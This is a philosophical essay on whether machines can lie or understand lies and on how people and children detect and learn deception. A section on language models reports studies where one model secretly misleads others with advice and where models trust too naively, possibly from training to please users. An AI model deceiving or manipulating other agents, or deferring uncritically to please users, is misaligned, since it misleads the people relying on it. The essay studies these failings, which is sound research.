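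The test may show less than this. Failing to return someone's effort is unfair only if they can be treated unfairly. A system might therefore reliably give proper weight to what its user wants to know and still have no claim on her, because she can't harm it. Almotahari would reply that this is not respect, because part of respecting someone is gaining a claim to their respect in return. But that makes vulnerability part of the definition of respect, so the chatbot fails the test because it can't be hurt, whatever it does for its user.

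Almotahari also argues that a model without respect for its listeners doesn't understand what it is for a sentence to be true, which bears directly on whether it could understand lies. Somebody who can sort chess positions into wins and other results, but doesn't know that players try to win, doesn't understand winning. Following the philosopher Michael Dummett, Almotahari says that understanding truth likewise requires knowing that speakers aim at it and knowing how to regulate one's own statements accordingly. Almotahari argues that a model without respect for its listeners doesn't know how to regulate its statements in this way.

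This step is doubtful because a swindler can have no respect for his victim and still know what would make his sentences true and how an honest person would use them. Almotahari can answer that the swindler is at least capable of respect and exploits a practice he could take part in honestly. That answer defends the argument only if a being that cannot be hurt also cannot learn how truth governs honest speech, which is the point in dispute. Almotahari also leaves open whether language models can be insincere.

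### A body that can fail

Enactivism explains a language model's lack of a stake by the fact that it is not alive. It treats thinking and speaking as things a living creature does to keep itself going among others, not as the processing of symbols. Birhane and McGann (2024) apply this view to language models in *Large Models of What?*. They reject the assumptions that a language is a complete thing with a fixed set of essential features, and that data can capture all of it. They hold that a speaker needs embodiment, participation and precariousness, none of which a text corpus can supply. Embodiment means having a body with its own history and limits. Participation means taking part in exchanges that no participant fully controls and that change everyone involved. Precariousness means that the speaker's existence can end, and that what she does affects whether it continues.

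Some people who deny that language models are agents still accept that they converse. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe ChatGPT as a library that talks. They think it has no goals of its own, but that people can have genuine conversations with it.

On the enactive account, Anna could lose Ben's help when she badly needs it because she lied about the key, whereas a chatbot's false answer has no such consequence for the chatbot. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, tried to build an artificial agent for which words have such consequences. They turned the three requirements into criteria that a simulation can meet. By their criteria, a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations fails all three, and SayCan, the robot that fetches a sponge, meets only the embodiment criterion. They count six earlier systems as meeting all three, including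 one in which language agents negotiate over scarce resources and can die.

Their own system, the Embodied Mortal Agent, has a simulated body that starts with 350 points of health. Health can only fall, and the same blow does more damage as it falls. The agent dies when its health reaches zero. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in either a polite or a businesslike way, and the agent chooses one of four responses. It can refuse in silence, refuse but appeal for protection, answer and appeal for protection, or answer and propose protection as a fair return. The partner then either protects the agent from the wear of that encounter or does not.

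The agent keeps a record of which response earned protection, from whom, and after what kind of request. From this record it estimates the probability *p* that a response will earn protection now, and it values the response as

*V* = *p* · *R*(protected) + (1 − *p*) · *R*(unprotected)

where *R* is the life the agent could expect to have left after the encounter if it stayed silent and unprotected from then on. It usually chooses the response with the highest value, but uncertainty about *p* leads it to try others too.

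Leaving aside the growing fragility, an unprotected encounter does 4 units of damage, an appeal without an answer does 0.25, and an appeal with either kind of answer does 1.75. An appeal without an answer is better than silence if it earns protection more than once in sixteen times, since 0.25 / 4 = 1/16. Answering adds 1.5 units of damage, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of protection by more than 37.5 percentage points.

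In half of the simulated lives, Chen and Chen scripted the partners to favour an appeal after a polite request and a proposed exchange after a businesslike one. In the other half, they scripted the reverse. After up to 60 encounters, agents in the two halves had learned opposite habits, which they also applied to new requests from strangers. When Chen and Chen shuffled the records so that the phrasing of a request no longer matched what had followed it, the habits almost disappeared. Making an agent give the favoured kind of answer rather than the other raised the chance of protection by about a third. Agents that took account of phrasing and partner lived about 1.5 encounters longer than agents that ignored both, out of roughly 27.

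Chen and Chen also changed an agent's health while keeping its history the same. Its choices shifted slightly, by about five percentage points more than in a version that ignored its health when planning. They then compared mortal agents with agents whose health they restored after every encounter, and with agents whose health never changed. Agents in the last two groups still used the expressions they had learned, and partners still responded, but the responses no longer affected the agent's health at the start of the next encounter. This follows largely from the design, because restoring an agent's health erases any change from the encounter, and Chen and Chen gave both versions a goal that didn't mention health.

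The rule for learning how partners respond doesn't use the agent's health. Mortality affects what a successful appeal is worth to the agent, but the agent doesn't need to be mortal to learn which words succeed. Its mortality is also limited, since a death ended only one of several futures that Chen and Chen ran from the same saved copy. They acknowledge that a physical body exposed to real wear would be a stronger case.

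Whether anything the agent expresses can be true or false of its body matters more for an understanding of lying, but nothing in the experiment depends on it. None of the four responses is a false answer, because the agent either gives the answer its partner asked for or withholds it. An appeal asks for protection and an exchange proposes a bargain, and neither is true or false in the way that a report is. People can hint at a false need when they ask for help, as a healthy beggar does by wearing a bandage. But the agent's expressions have fixed wording, so an agent in perfect health appeals in the same words as one that is about to die. The partner's response depends on the phrasing of the request and on the expression, never on the agent's health. The agent has learned to influence its partners by predicting what they will do, not what they will believe, and this is not the same as learning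 to lie to them.

Researchers could study lying by letting agents report their health to partners, who could protect those that report serious damage. If partners could sometimes inspect an agent's body, and some agents had faulty sensors, there would be both exaggerations and honest mistakes to tell apart.

### When people blame a robot

Most people seem ready to say that machines lie, though philosophers doubt that they can. Kneer (2020), in *Can a robot lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. In one version she is in her office. In the other, she has left the hotel without Ken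 knowing, so his statement is true.

When the statement was false, 92 per cent said Ken lied, whether he was a man or a robot. When it was true by accident, 75 per cent said the man lied and 64 per cent said the robot did. In every version, roughly 80 per cent or more thought he intended to deceive the guest. Participants' ratings of how much blame Ken deserved didn't differ significantly between the man and the robot.

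Readers, however, learn from the story what the robot knows and thinks. If they accept that Ken thinks the manager is upstairs, they have little reason to treat him differently because he is a robot. The experiment therefore shows that people's concept of lying doesn't exclude machines, but it can't show that any actual robot has the beliefs that Ken has in the story. Kneer grants that robots may lack intentions in a demanding philosophical sense, but argues that this matters little in practice because people will deal with robots according to the intentions they attribute to them.

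Blame from people also doesn't show that a robot can answer for what it said, since somebody can curse a car that won't start and an inquiry can blame a dead captain for a shipwreck. Blame would count as a sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense only if it affected the robot, for example if people stopped relying on it when it needed them to rely on it. A user's sense of betrayal has the same limitation. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* notes that users who discover a robot's hidden abilities could feel betrayed, but they could feel this about a machine that has no idea of trust. Kneer is also concerned that people who blame the robot may blame its owners too little, which would benefit a company that used robots for dishonest marketing.

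### A penalty and a norm

Even if blame reaches the speaker and harms it, the speaker could learn only that being caught is bad for it. If a speaker gains 1 unit from a lie and loses 4 when it is caught, it benefits on average from lying whenever the chance of being caught is below one in four. A learner that adjusts to these figures will tell the truth to people who check and lie to people who don't. Almotahari borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall that fits this attitude. A boxer respects his opponent's left hook, but he thinks ignoring it would be dangerous, not wrong.

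A penalty also teaches the wrong rule if it depends on whether a statement turns out to be false. If Ben fines Anna whenever the box is empty, he fines her for honest mistakes and lets her off when a lie happens to be true. She will learn to avoid statements that Ben might find to be false. She could do better if Ben first tried to find out what she had believed, forgave her mistakes, and objected even to lies that did him no harm. She would then have to distinguish lies from mistakes to predict his reactions. This gives interaction with other people a role that a falling number on a health meter doesn't have. Parents usually also tell a child why they are cross.

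Even a learner that perfectly predicts how others react to lies might treat those reactions only as penalties to avoid. Suppose a village abolishes every penalty for lies told on a Tuesday. Somebody who knows only the penalties would see no reason not to lie that day. Somebody who understands the norm would see that if Anna lied to Ben, he would still have a complaint, because she asked him to trust her. Anna may understand this and lie anyway, since people knowingly break norms they understand. What an agent does when nobody can punish it is therefore better evidence of its honesty than of its understanding. An experimenter would learn more about its understanding from how it judges other people's lies and whether it withdraws one of its own after the danger of discovery has passed.

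Defenders of the text view can accept all this, since people also write complaints about lies that did them no harm. A language model might well judge the Tuesday lies correctly. If it also judged unfamiliar cases correctly, anyone who still denied that it understood lying would have to say what else understanding involves.

### Suffering, and people with little to lose

Some would say that having something at stake involves being able to suffer. Almotahari's account suggests this, because it ties respect to a harm that disrespect can do. Simpson requires a liar to recognise another mind, to control what she shows of her own and to know what trust is, but he doesn't mention pain. Trusting somebody does seem to require that things can go badly for the truster if the other party lets them down. But things can go badly for an agent that merely has goals, as when a false report sends it to the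 wrong place and it fails at its task. Whether the agent also feels anything affects how much its failure matters morally, but it is less clear that feeling affects whether the agent can understand what the other party did. People understand betrayals that never hurt them, such as Judas's.

People who have little left to lose are also a problem for this view. Pablo already faces a firing squad when he lies to the officers, so no penalty for lying could make his position much worse. A dying man with no friends or property knows what a lie is, and so does a hermit who expects never to see anyone again. If understanding a lie depended on what one stood to lose by telling it, these people would understand lying less as they had less to lose, which nobody believes.

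One answer is that liars with nothing at stake learned what lying is when they did have something to lose. Almotahari makes a similar distinction with a violinist who has hurt her hand. She still knows how to play a sonata although she can't play it now, and she could again if the injury healed. Almotahari says a present-day language model would need to gain something it never had. This answer drops the requirement that a liar have something at stake when he lies, and requires instead that he had something at stake when he learned what lying is.

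Ludwig's Robin, who forms by chance on a desert island with an adult's brain, makes even that claim doubtful. She has never lost anything or trusted anybody, but she would presumably understand a story about a false friend as well as her original does. But Robin now has a life to lose, and the dying man once had one to look forward to. Both have had something at stake, so what people say about them can't settle whether a being that never did could understand a lie.

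## How a listener can tell a lie from a mistake

Checking a statement can show that it was false, but not whether the speaker lied or made a mistake. To tell the two apart, a listener can ask what the speaker stood to gain. In *Gullible's travel*, a review of how children become wary listeners, Mascaro and Morin (2014) point out that lies, unlike mistakes, typically benefit the speaker. A liar's false statements should therefore mostly be ones that benefit the liar.

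### Two mechanics who are wrong equally often

Ruth manages a fleet of taxis and relies on a mechanic to tell her which cars need new brake pads. On half the cars, she pays for each repair and he earns a commission. The others are under a fixed-price contract, so a false report about them gains him nothing. Ruth has another garage check everything he tells her, and she wants to know whether he is careless or self-serving. A careless mechanic would be wrong 30 per cent of the time about either kind of car. A self-serving one would be wrong 55 per cent of the time when a falsehood pays him and 5 per cent when it does not.

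Ruth can't tell the self-serving mechanic from the careless one just by counting false reports. The self-serving mechanic is wrong 55 per cent of the time when a false report would pay and 5 per cent of the time when it wouldn't. Each case makes up half of all occasions, so this mechanic is wrong (55 + 5) / 2 = 30 per cent of the time overall, as often as the careless one. If Ruth starts at even odds and only counts false reports, she will still be at even odds after a thousand reports.

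She does better if she also notes which cars earn him a commission. After one false report about such a car, the probability that he is self-serving is

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.30) ≈ 0.65

and after two it is

0.55² / (0.55² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.77

True reports also provide some evidence. The table gives the effect of a single report when Ruth starts at even odds.

| Report | Chance if careless | Chance if self-serving | Probability that he is self-serving |
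|---|---|---|---|
| False, commission car | 30% | 55% | 65% |
| True, commission car | 70% | 45% | 39% |
| False, contract car | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| True, contract car | 70% | 95% | 58% |

After forty reports, half of them about commission cars, either mechanic would typically have made twelve errors. About six of the careless mechanic's errors would concern commission cars, compared with eleven of the self-serving mechanic's. The self-serving mechanic would be about 800 times as likely as the careless one to produce a record with eleven of its twelve errors on commission cars.

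However, even odds may be too suspicious a starting point. Mascaro and Morin cite surveys in which American adults reported telling fewer than two lies a day. If Ruth started out thinking that only one mechanic in twenty was self-serving, two false reports about commission cars would raise the probability to 15 per cent.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average they were right only 54 per cent of the time. When Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, gave judges information about the speakers' incentives, accuracy was almost perfect. The researchers had designed the incentives to predict lying, so the result shows that people can use this information, but it doesn't show that incentives predict lying as well in ordinary life. In another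 of the experiments, judges sometimes ignored a perfectly reliable clue from the situation and relied on behaviour that didn't indicate whether the speaker was lying.

Sperber et al. (2010) call a listener's caution epistemic vigilance. They argue that the main problem in relying on what other people tell us is the speakers' interests and honesty, rather than their competence. Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, draws partly on research into lie detection to argue that listeners' vigilance explains little of why communication is reliable. If speakers are mostly honest, a child will seldom be harmed by trusting them, but she will also have few lies to learn from.

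### The mechanic who believes what suits him

Ruth's method can fail if a third mechanic is sincere but prone to wishful thinking, which Yongsatianchot and Marsella describe in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* as a tendency to think good things more likely than they are. He would like the commission, so when a pad is hard to judge, he sees a worn one. If he is also wrong about 55 per cent of commission cars and 5 per cent of contract cars, his percentages match the self-serving mechanic's in every row of the table, and Ruth cannot distinguish him from a liar by his record of true and false reports, however long it is.

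To do that, Ruth needs evidence of what he believed, such as evidence of what he had seen. Suppose his electronic gauge stores its readings, and Ruth learns that he measured a pad at eight millimetres just before telling her that it was down to two. Wishful thinking can sway someone's judgement of a borderline reading, but it rarely makes them mistake eight millimetres for two.

The other kind of evidence is an act that contradicts his words. Suppose he tells Ruth that some pads are dangerously worn, then takes them home and fits them to his daughter's car. If a liar would do this with one set in ten, and a sincere mechanic with one in two hundred, this act alone would raise the probability that he lied from 50 to about 95 per cent. Such evidence can still mislead, because he may have read the gauge while thinking about another car or picked up the wrong box.

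Ruth needs different concepts for each kind of evidence. She can use the commission just by keeping separate counts for the two kinds of car, which a simple program could do without any idea of what the mechanic thinks. To use the gauge, she must understand that he saw the reading, that seeing it would normally give him a belief about the pad, and that this belief may differ from what he told her. To interpret the pads on his daughter's car, she must work out what someone who wanted his daughter to be safe would do if he believed the pads were dangerous. If lying requires an intention to deceive, she must also consider what he wanted her to believe.

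This is a problem for anyone who thinks a learner can find out what a lie is just by checking statements. A learner with no idea of belief could watch the mechanic fit the pads and see nothing odd. Defenders of the shared-world view can reply that she might form the idea of belief by trying to predict people. What a speaker has seen, what he says and what he does next are connected, and she may predict them best by supposing that he has his own view of the facts. To do this, she would need to observe much more than whether his statements were true. But a reader might form the same hypothesis from stories, which often describe what people see, say and do.

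The difference between a lie and a mistake matters to Ruth only if she can do more than follow or ignore the mechanic's advice, as with the faulty sensor in the box game. She could ask him to write down each reading before he makes a recommendation. That might prevent wishful thinking, but a liar could still write down a false number.

### What children use, and when

Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, tested three- to five-year-olds on three parts of this task. Three-year-olds already preferred information from a benevolent speaker to that from a malevolent one. From the age of four, but not before, children understood that a lie was false when the experimenters had described the speaker as a liar. At about four, they also began to recognise a lie when they learned that the speaker intended to deceive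 them, and they kept improving over the next two years. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that these moral, epistemic and mindreading abilities are distinct and develop separately.

A child can prefer a kind speaker without thinking about anyone's beliefs. In the later tasks, the experimenters described the liar or his intention, so the results show when children can use such information, not when they can work it out from a series of false statements.

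Young children seem to find it hard to work out whether a speaker is lying or mistaken. In one hiding game, the experimenter called a misleading adult "tricky", and the adult kept the sticker whenever the child chose the wrong bowl. Three-year-olds kept trusting her despite this evidence of her motive. According to Mascaro and Morin, children start to distrust a single misleading informant at four or five, and three-year-olds also keep trusting informants who are merely mistaken. The younger children's trust therefore can't be due only to a failure to understand malice.

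Children choose better whom to learn from when they can compare two speakers. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard experiment, in which one person names familiar objects correctly and another names them wrongly. Preschool children then prefer to learn new things from the accurate speaker. They can do this without thinking about why the other speaker was wrong, so the experiment shows that they keep track of errors, but not that they can tell mistakes from lies.

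*Epistemology for Beginners* gives two competing explanations for why three-year-olds trust what they are told. They may not yet understand that people can believe or say false things, even though they understand pretending. Or they may be able to treat a statement as false but rarely do so because they expect people to tell the truth. An experiment by Mascaro supports the second explanation. When he told three-year-olds that a misleading informant's statement was "not true", or that the informant had made a mistake, they could work out where an object was. In *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017) likewise argue that young children miss deception because they have a trusting attitude that helps them communicate.

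Some three-year-olds seem to learn to avoid being misled without suspecting anyone of deceiving them. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* discusses experiments in which they kept following a misleading adult who pointed or spoke, but soon learned to search elsewhere when she put an arrow on the empty container. They may have stopped trusting her, or they may have kept trusting her and decided that the arrow meant "not here". In the second case, they learned a new code by checking the containers, much as players in a signalling game learn one from outcomes, and learned nothing about deception.

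Mascaro and Morin note that children become more wary at about the age when many start spending more time with other children. A parent's interests largely overlap with a child's, but another child may want the same toy. This explanation gives interaction an important role, but it relies on the two changes happening at about the same time, when other abilities are also developing.

At around five, children start to mistrust informants whose interests oppose their own, such as an opponent in a competitive game, according to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*. The children in that study, who belong to the Hai||om people of northern Namibia, mistrusted such peers but didn't deceive them, so children can suspect deception even when they don't deceive others themselves.

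In *The Development of Cynicism* (2005), Candice Mills and Frank Keil asked children why a speaker had said something false. *You would say that* (Jarrett, 2005) describes a story in which a boy called Michael runs a race for a prize and the result is unclear. Eight- and ten-year-olds were more likely to believe him if he said he had lost than if he said he had won. Six-year-olds did the opposite, apparently because they assumed that somebody who wants to win will do so. But once they knew a claim was false, even six-year-olds tended to call it a lie if it served the speaker's interest and a mistake if it went against that interest.

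So they were drawing the same inference as Ruth, and it would lead them to misjudge the wishful mechanic. Mills and Keil also offered the children unintentional bias as an explanation, but only the oldest, about twelve, often chose it. Younger children may still have some grasp of bias. In *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, seven-year-olds rated other people as more likely than themselves to behave in biased ways. Perhaps they know people can be biased but don't think of it when a lie would explain the falsehood just as well.

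Who benefits from a statement can also affect whether children see it as untrue. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, Chinese four- and five-year-olds were more inclined to regard an untrue statement as true if it benefited both sides than if it benefited only the speaker. Some young children who seem to be judging whether a speaker lied may therefore be judging whether he is selfish.

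A speaker's broken commitments apparently don't make children doubt her other claims. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* found that an adult's record of keeping or breaking commitments affected how long children waited for a reward and how they shared, but not whose claims about hidden objects they believed. The speakers in the hidden-object task made no promises, so the children may have thought the record irrelevant. They could reasonably think that somebody who forgets promises still knows where a toy is.

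### Statements that checking cannot reach

Ruth's calculation starts with a report that another garage can check. Nobody can directly check a guest's claim that he enjoyed the dinner, but his host may infer that he didn't after finding the food in the hedge. A man who promises to repay a loan on Friday and doesn't may have lied about his intention, changed his mind or lost his wages. If he had already booked a flight abroad for Thursday when he promised, he probably never meant to pay. Even clues like these may be gone when a claim concerns the distant past, as in the case of the town clerk who destroyed every record of the outbreak.

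A listener can still carry over what she has learned from statements she could check. Suppose Ruth has caught the mechanic in two falsehoods about commission cars, and so puts the probability that he is self-serving at 77 per cent. He now reports a noise that he heard on a test drive and that nobody else can hear. If the repair would earn him a commission, the chance that his report is false is

0.77 × 0.55 + 0.23 × 0.30 ≈ 0.49

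If it would not, the chance is about 0.11. Access to a shared world therefore helps her even with statements about things she cannot observe.

But this assumes that the mechanic lies equally often whether or not Ruth can catch him. A shrewder mechanic would tell the truth about brake pads, which she can check, and make up noises, which she can't. Her checks would then lead her to believe him about the noises too.

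A lie that happens to be true also makes the record misleading. Suppose the self-serving mechanic thinks a commission car's pads are good, says they are worn, and turns out to be right. He has lied, but Ruth counts this as a true report about a commission car. If she started at even odds, her probability that he is self-serving falls to 39 per cent.

A listener can't detect a true but misleading statement just by checking whether it is true. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. If 20 of 100 patients improved, a listener who looks up those 20 will find that they did get better. To recognize that the report is misleading, she has to consider what else the investigator could have said. If most patients had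 improved, someone with an interest in selling the drug would have said "most". But an assistant who had seen only those 20 files might make the same report in good faith, so she also needs to know what the speaker had seen.

People find this kind of reasoning difficult. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people guessed the size and position of a rectangle from clues. Some sources tried to mislead them but could not lie. If the clues are points inside the rectangle, for example, such a source could choose points that are all in one corner. The study found limits in how well people reason about both deliberately misleading clues and random ones.

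Speakers may not lose much persuasive power by sticking to the truth. In a randomized experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selectively chosen facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*). The linguist Anne Reboul points out that misleading also lets a speaker pass on false information without being caught as a liar, and so keep a reputation for reliability. If checking makes lying risky, it may encourage speakers to mislead instead.

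### Whether language models allow for a speaker's motives

Language models offer a test of the claim that a learner can pick up this kind of vigilance from text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared them with people and with a mathematical model of a rational listener. The rational listener assumes that a speaker weighs both parties' interests:

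*R*(joint) = *λ* · *R*(listener) + (1 − *λ*) · *R*(speaker)

Here *R* is what a person gains from the listener's action, and *λ* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for purely selfish to 1 for purely altruistic. Suppose needless brake pads cost Ruth 100 and earn the mechanic 60. Recommending them has a positive joint value for him if 60(1 − *λ*) is greater than 100*λ*, or *λ* is below 0.375. If his commission is 300 instead, the limit rises to 0.75, so a much more considerate mechanic might be tempted. A listener who knows the commission can infer this temptation and discount his advice accordingly.

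In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. They then saw another player's number, either as advice or as an answer they had secretly observed. Like people, both models shifted their estimates more towards secretly observed answers than towards advice. They also shifted more when the rewards favoured cooperation rather than competition.

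In another experiment, speakers who ranged from strangers to close partners recommended products for different payments. The correlation with people's judgments was above 0.9 for models that answered without a chain of reasoning first, and between 0.64 and 0.87 for reasoning models. When Wu and colleagues then used 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, the match with the rational listener fell below 0.2. It improved considerably when a prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives.

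The models could therefore take motive into account but often failed to when a realistic text didn't draw attention to it. As with the burglar tests, the scores are weak evidence about what can be learned from text alone. The benchmark also can't distinguish a liar from a wishful thinker, because it treats a speaker as choosing words for their effects and includes no separate term for what the speaker believes.

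Newer models show a similar gap between judgment and action. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as choosing the best of several online offers while avoiding a scam. Working alone, each model had an average success rate between 67 and 74 per cent. When another model secretly tried to mislead them with its advice, their success rate fell by about 41 percentage points. Yet when the models were asked to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, their average rating was −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good advice. The study used only 24 tasks, but the effect was large and appeared in all six models.

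Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust and suggest that training models to satisfy users may have caused it. The models resemble the three-year-olds who could treat a statement as false but did so only after an explicit warning. Warning the models that the advice might be manipulative raised their success under bad advice by 18 points, but it also made them ignore good advice more often. Relatedly, Kwon (2026) found in *They Infer What You Meant* that models represent what a person is trying to do with a message more reliably than they act on it. Models may also be slow to suspect ill will. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) finds that models rate motives as less malicious than people do, although it remains open whether this affects how models judge lies.

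Robinson and colleagues also built a system that keeps a running estimate of the advisor's goodwill. The model rates each recommended action without seeing the advice, and the system lowers the estimate if the rating is bad. For example, a rating of −0.5 takes the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.44. The system follows advice that conflicts with the model's own choice only if the estimate is higher than the model's expected success rate on its own. Under bad advice, the system improved performance by 36 points, twice as much as the warning.

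But the estimate would fall by the same amount if the advisor had misread an advertisement. The system treats every bad recommendation as evidence of malice, because it has no information about what the advisor had seen or stood to gain.

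## How children come to deceive

Telling a lie and recognising one both seem to require the idea that somebody can believe something false. Children may need this idea before they can deceive anyone, in which case practice with other people only lets them use it. Or they may get the idea from practice, by saying something false, watching somebody act on it and working out why. Psychologists have looked for evidence of both possibilities, mostly with a hiding game that a child can win only by misleading an adult.

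### Ten days with two cups

In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), Ding, Heyman and colleagues played this game with preschoolers in China who were, on average, just under three years old (34.7 months). The adult closed her eyes while the child hid a treat under one of two cups. She then opened them, asked where the treat was, and looked under the cup the child indicated. If she found the treat, she kept it, and otherwise the child did. The adult explained these rules but didn't suggest lying. Each child played ten rounds a day for ten days.

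Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too* reports that on the first day the children misled the adult in only 12 per cent of rounds, though pointing at random would have won them half the treats. Most told the truth and lost every time. The average rate of deception rose to 50 per cent on the second day, 64 per cent on the fourth and 84 per cent on the tenth.

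Individual children changed more suddenly than these averages did. The researchers distinguished three groups. Children in the fast group misled the adult in 35 per cent of rounds on the first day and in every round from the second day on. The middle group never misled her on the first day, but did so in 67 per cent of rounds by the fourth and in all of them by the eighth. The slow group misled her in only 41 per cent of rounds by the end.

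The averages also give a rough estimate of how many children discovered deception. Only the fast group misled the adult on the first day, so it must have contained about a third of the children (0.12 / 0.35 ≈ 0.34). On the last day, only the slow group misled the adult less than 100 per cent of the time, so it must have contained just over a quarter (0.16 / 0.59 ≈ 0.27). Nearly three in four children therefore ended up deceiving the adult every time.

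Children discovered how to deceive faster if they scored higher on tests of theory of mind and of executive function, which includes planning, holding back an impulse and switching between tasks. Gail Heyman, one of the researchers, concludes that competitive games can help children see that deception is useful, but only once they have the skills to work this out.

### The rule "point to the empty cup"

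A child could also win every round by following the rule "point to the empty cup", without knowing why it works. The urn learner in the signalling game would eventually behave the same way, because only misleading signals would earn it a treat.

The fast children learned too suddenly to fit that model. Suppose the urn starts with one misleading ball and seven honest ones, and the learner wins four treats on the first day. The learner will then start the second day with five misleading balls out of twelve, and will mislead the adult about 42 per cent of the time. The fast children won almost as many treats on the first day, then never pointed to the right cup again. They seem to have worked something out, but it may have been about the cups rather than the adult's beliefs.

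The test scores don't settle the matter. A child who is good at switching between tasks should find it easier to stop pointing at the treat, however she thinks about the game. The link with theory of mind is more suggestive, but a child who does well on those tests may simply be better at following an adult's questions.

A better test would change the game once the child had learned to win it. The adult could let the child see her peek, as in the test for the child with the sweet. Or a new adult could join the child's side and give the child every treat he finds. The child would now lose treats by following the rule, and should drop it at once if she understands what pointing does. Neither the study's abstract nor Heyman's account mentions such a test. The study therefore shows that most children can discover within days how to win by misleading somebody, but it leaves open what they understand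 about it.

A child who fails to deceive an opponent in a game may also understand more than she shows. *Deceptive behaviour in autism* (Bagnall, Russell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies, some of which used boxes with windows that only the participant could see through. In one study, autistic participants often pointed to the box with the prize in it instead of the empty one. They did no better when the researchers removed the opponent, and misjudging an opponent's beliefs can't explain failure when there is nobody to deceive. They may have found it hard to point away from something they wanted.

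Another study in the review supports a different explanation. Autistic children could physically stop an opponent from reaching a reward, but they generally did worse than other children when they had to lie or point to the wrong place. They evidently understood that they were supposed to keep the reward from the opponent and had enough self-control to do it, so the researchers concluded that their difficulty was with manipulating beliefs.

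### Misleading someone without knowing where they will look

Three studies in the review asked participants to predict the effect of their own deception. In one, participants hid an object and could then lay a false trail, or wipe out the real trail and lie about where the object was. Six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults misled their opponent, but only two of the six could say where the opponent would look. Of the 15 non-autistic children who misled their opponent, 12 could say this.

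In another study, 10 of 12 autistic participants deceived the opponent, and seven of these ten made the right prediction. In the third, only one of 12 did both. The samples are far too small to show how common the combination is, and the participants varied widely in age and verbal ability. But across the first two studies, seven people deceived someone and then wrongly predicted what that person would do. Some may have misunderstood the question, and others may have learned what to do in a hiding game without connecting it to what the opponent would think.

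Teaching children to lie leaves a similar uncertainty about what they understand. In one small study, researchers used rules, role-play and feedback to teach three autistic children to tell polite lies about unwanted presents. All three learned to lie with a sincere tone and a suitable expression, including to adults who had not taken part in the training. But the situation was the same each time, so Bagnall and colleagues can't tell whether the children understood more about deception or had learned what to say when given a present.

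None of this means that autistic people in general can't understand deception. In one study, autistic adults with above-average IQ deceived a computer opponent as successfully as non-autistic adults did. Bagnall and colleagues caution that a computer has no beliefs, so the game may measure only skills associated with deception. They also discuss two studies of autobiographical accounts, in which autistic adults described choosing when to tell people about their autism, and some expressed reluctance to deceive others.

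### Teaching children about beliefs

A more direct test of whether understanding leads to deception is to teach children about beliefs and see whether they start to deceive. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, did this with 42 children aged about three who had told the truth in all ten rounds of the cup game. The researchers randomly divided the children into two groups and gave each group six training sessions, one every other day.

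The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one of the tasks. An adult showed the child a pencil box and asked what was in it. After the child had seen that it didn't contain pencils, the adult asked what somebody else would think was inside. Children in the control group worked on quantities and physical concepts. When both groups played the cup game again, the children who had learned about beliefs lied in about six of the ten rounds, and the control group in fewer than two (South Carolina Public Radio, *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?*, 2015). The difference lasted more than a month.

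The children could hardly have learned the rule "point to the empty cup" from a pencil box, so this is better evidence than the ten-day study that thinking about beliefs helps children deceive. But pointing at random would produce an average of five misleading answers in ten rounds, so an average of six could come from children who were just less sure what to do. The study's abstract reports that the trained children deceived consistently, which counts against this explanation. The pencil box was also a trick played by an adult, and children who had seen several such tricks may have decided that tricking people was part of the fun.

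Practice also had an effect. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, report that when the children played the game on six consecutive days after the training, the control group lied more over time, though always less than the trained group.

The University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits* describes a later experiment that tested the opposite direction, whether learning to deceive helps children understand other minds. Over four days, 42 children who had shown no ability to lie, about 40 months old on average, played a hiding game. The researchers taught one group to win by misleading the adult and left the other untaught. Afterwards, the taught children did better on tests of theory of mind and self-control. So learning to deceive seems to improve children's understanding of other minds, at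 least for a short time. But these children didn't discover deception for themselves, and they may have learned more from the adult's instructions than from playing.

Not all children learn to deceive through practice without teaching. In *Give and take* (2022), 92 children aged three to five played a similar game in ten sessions. Some deceived the adult about 85 per cent of the time, while others never did. Theory-of-mind scores rose after the sessions, but they rise at this age anyway, and the study had no group that didn't play, so it can't show how much the game contributed.

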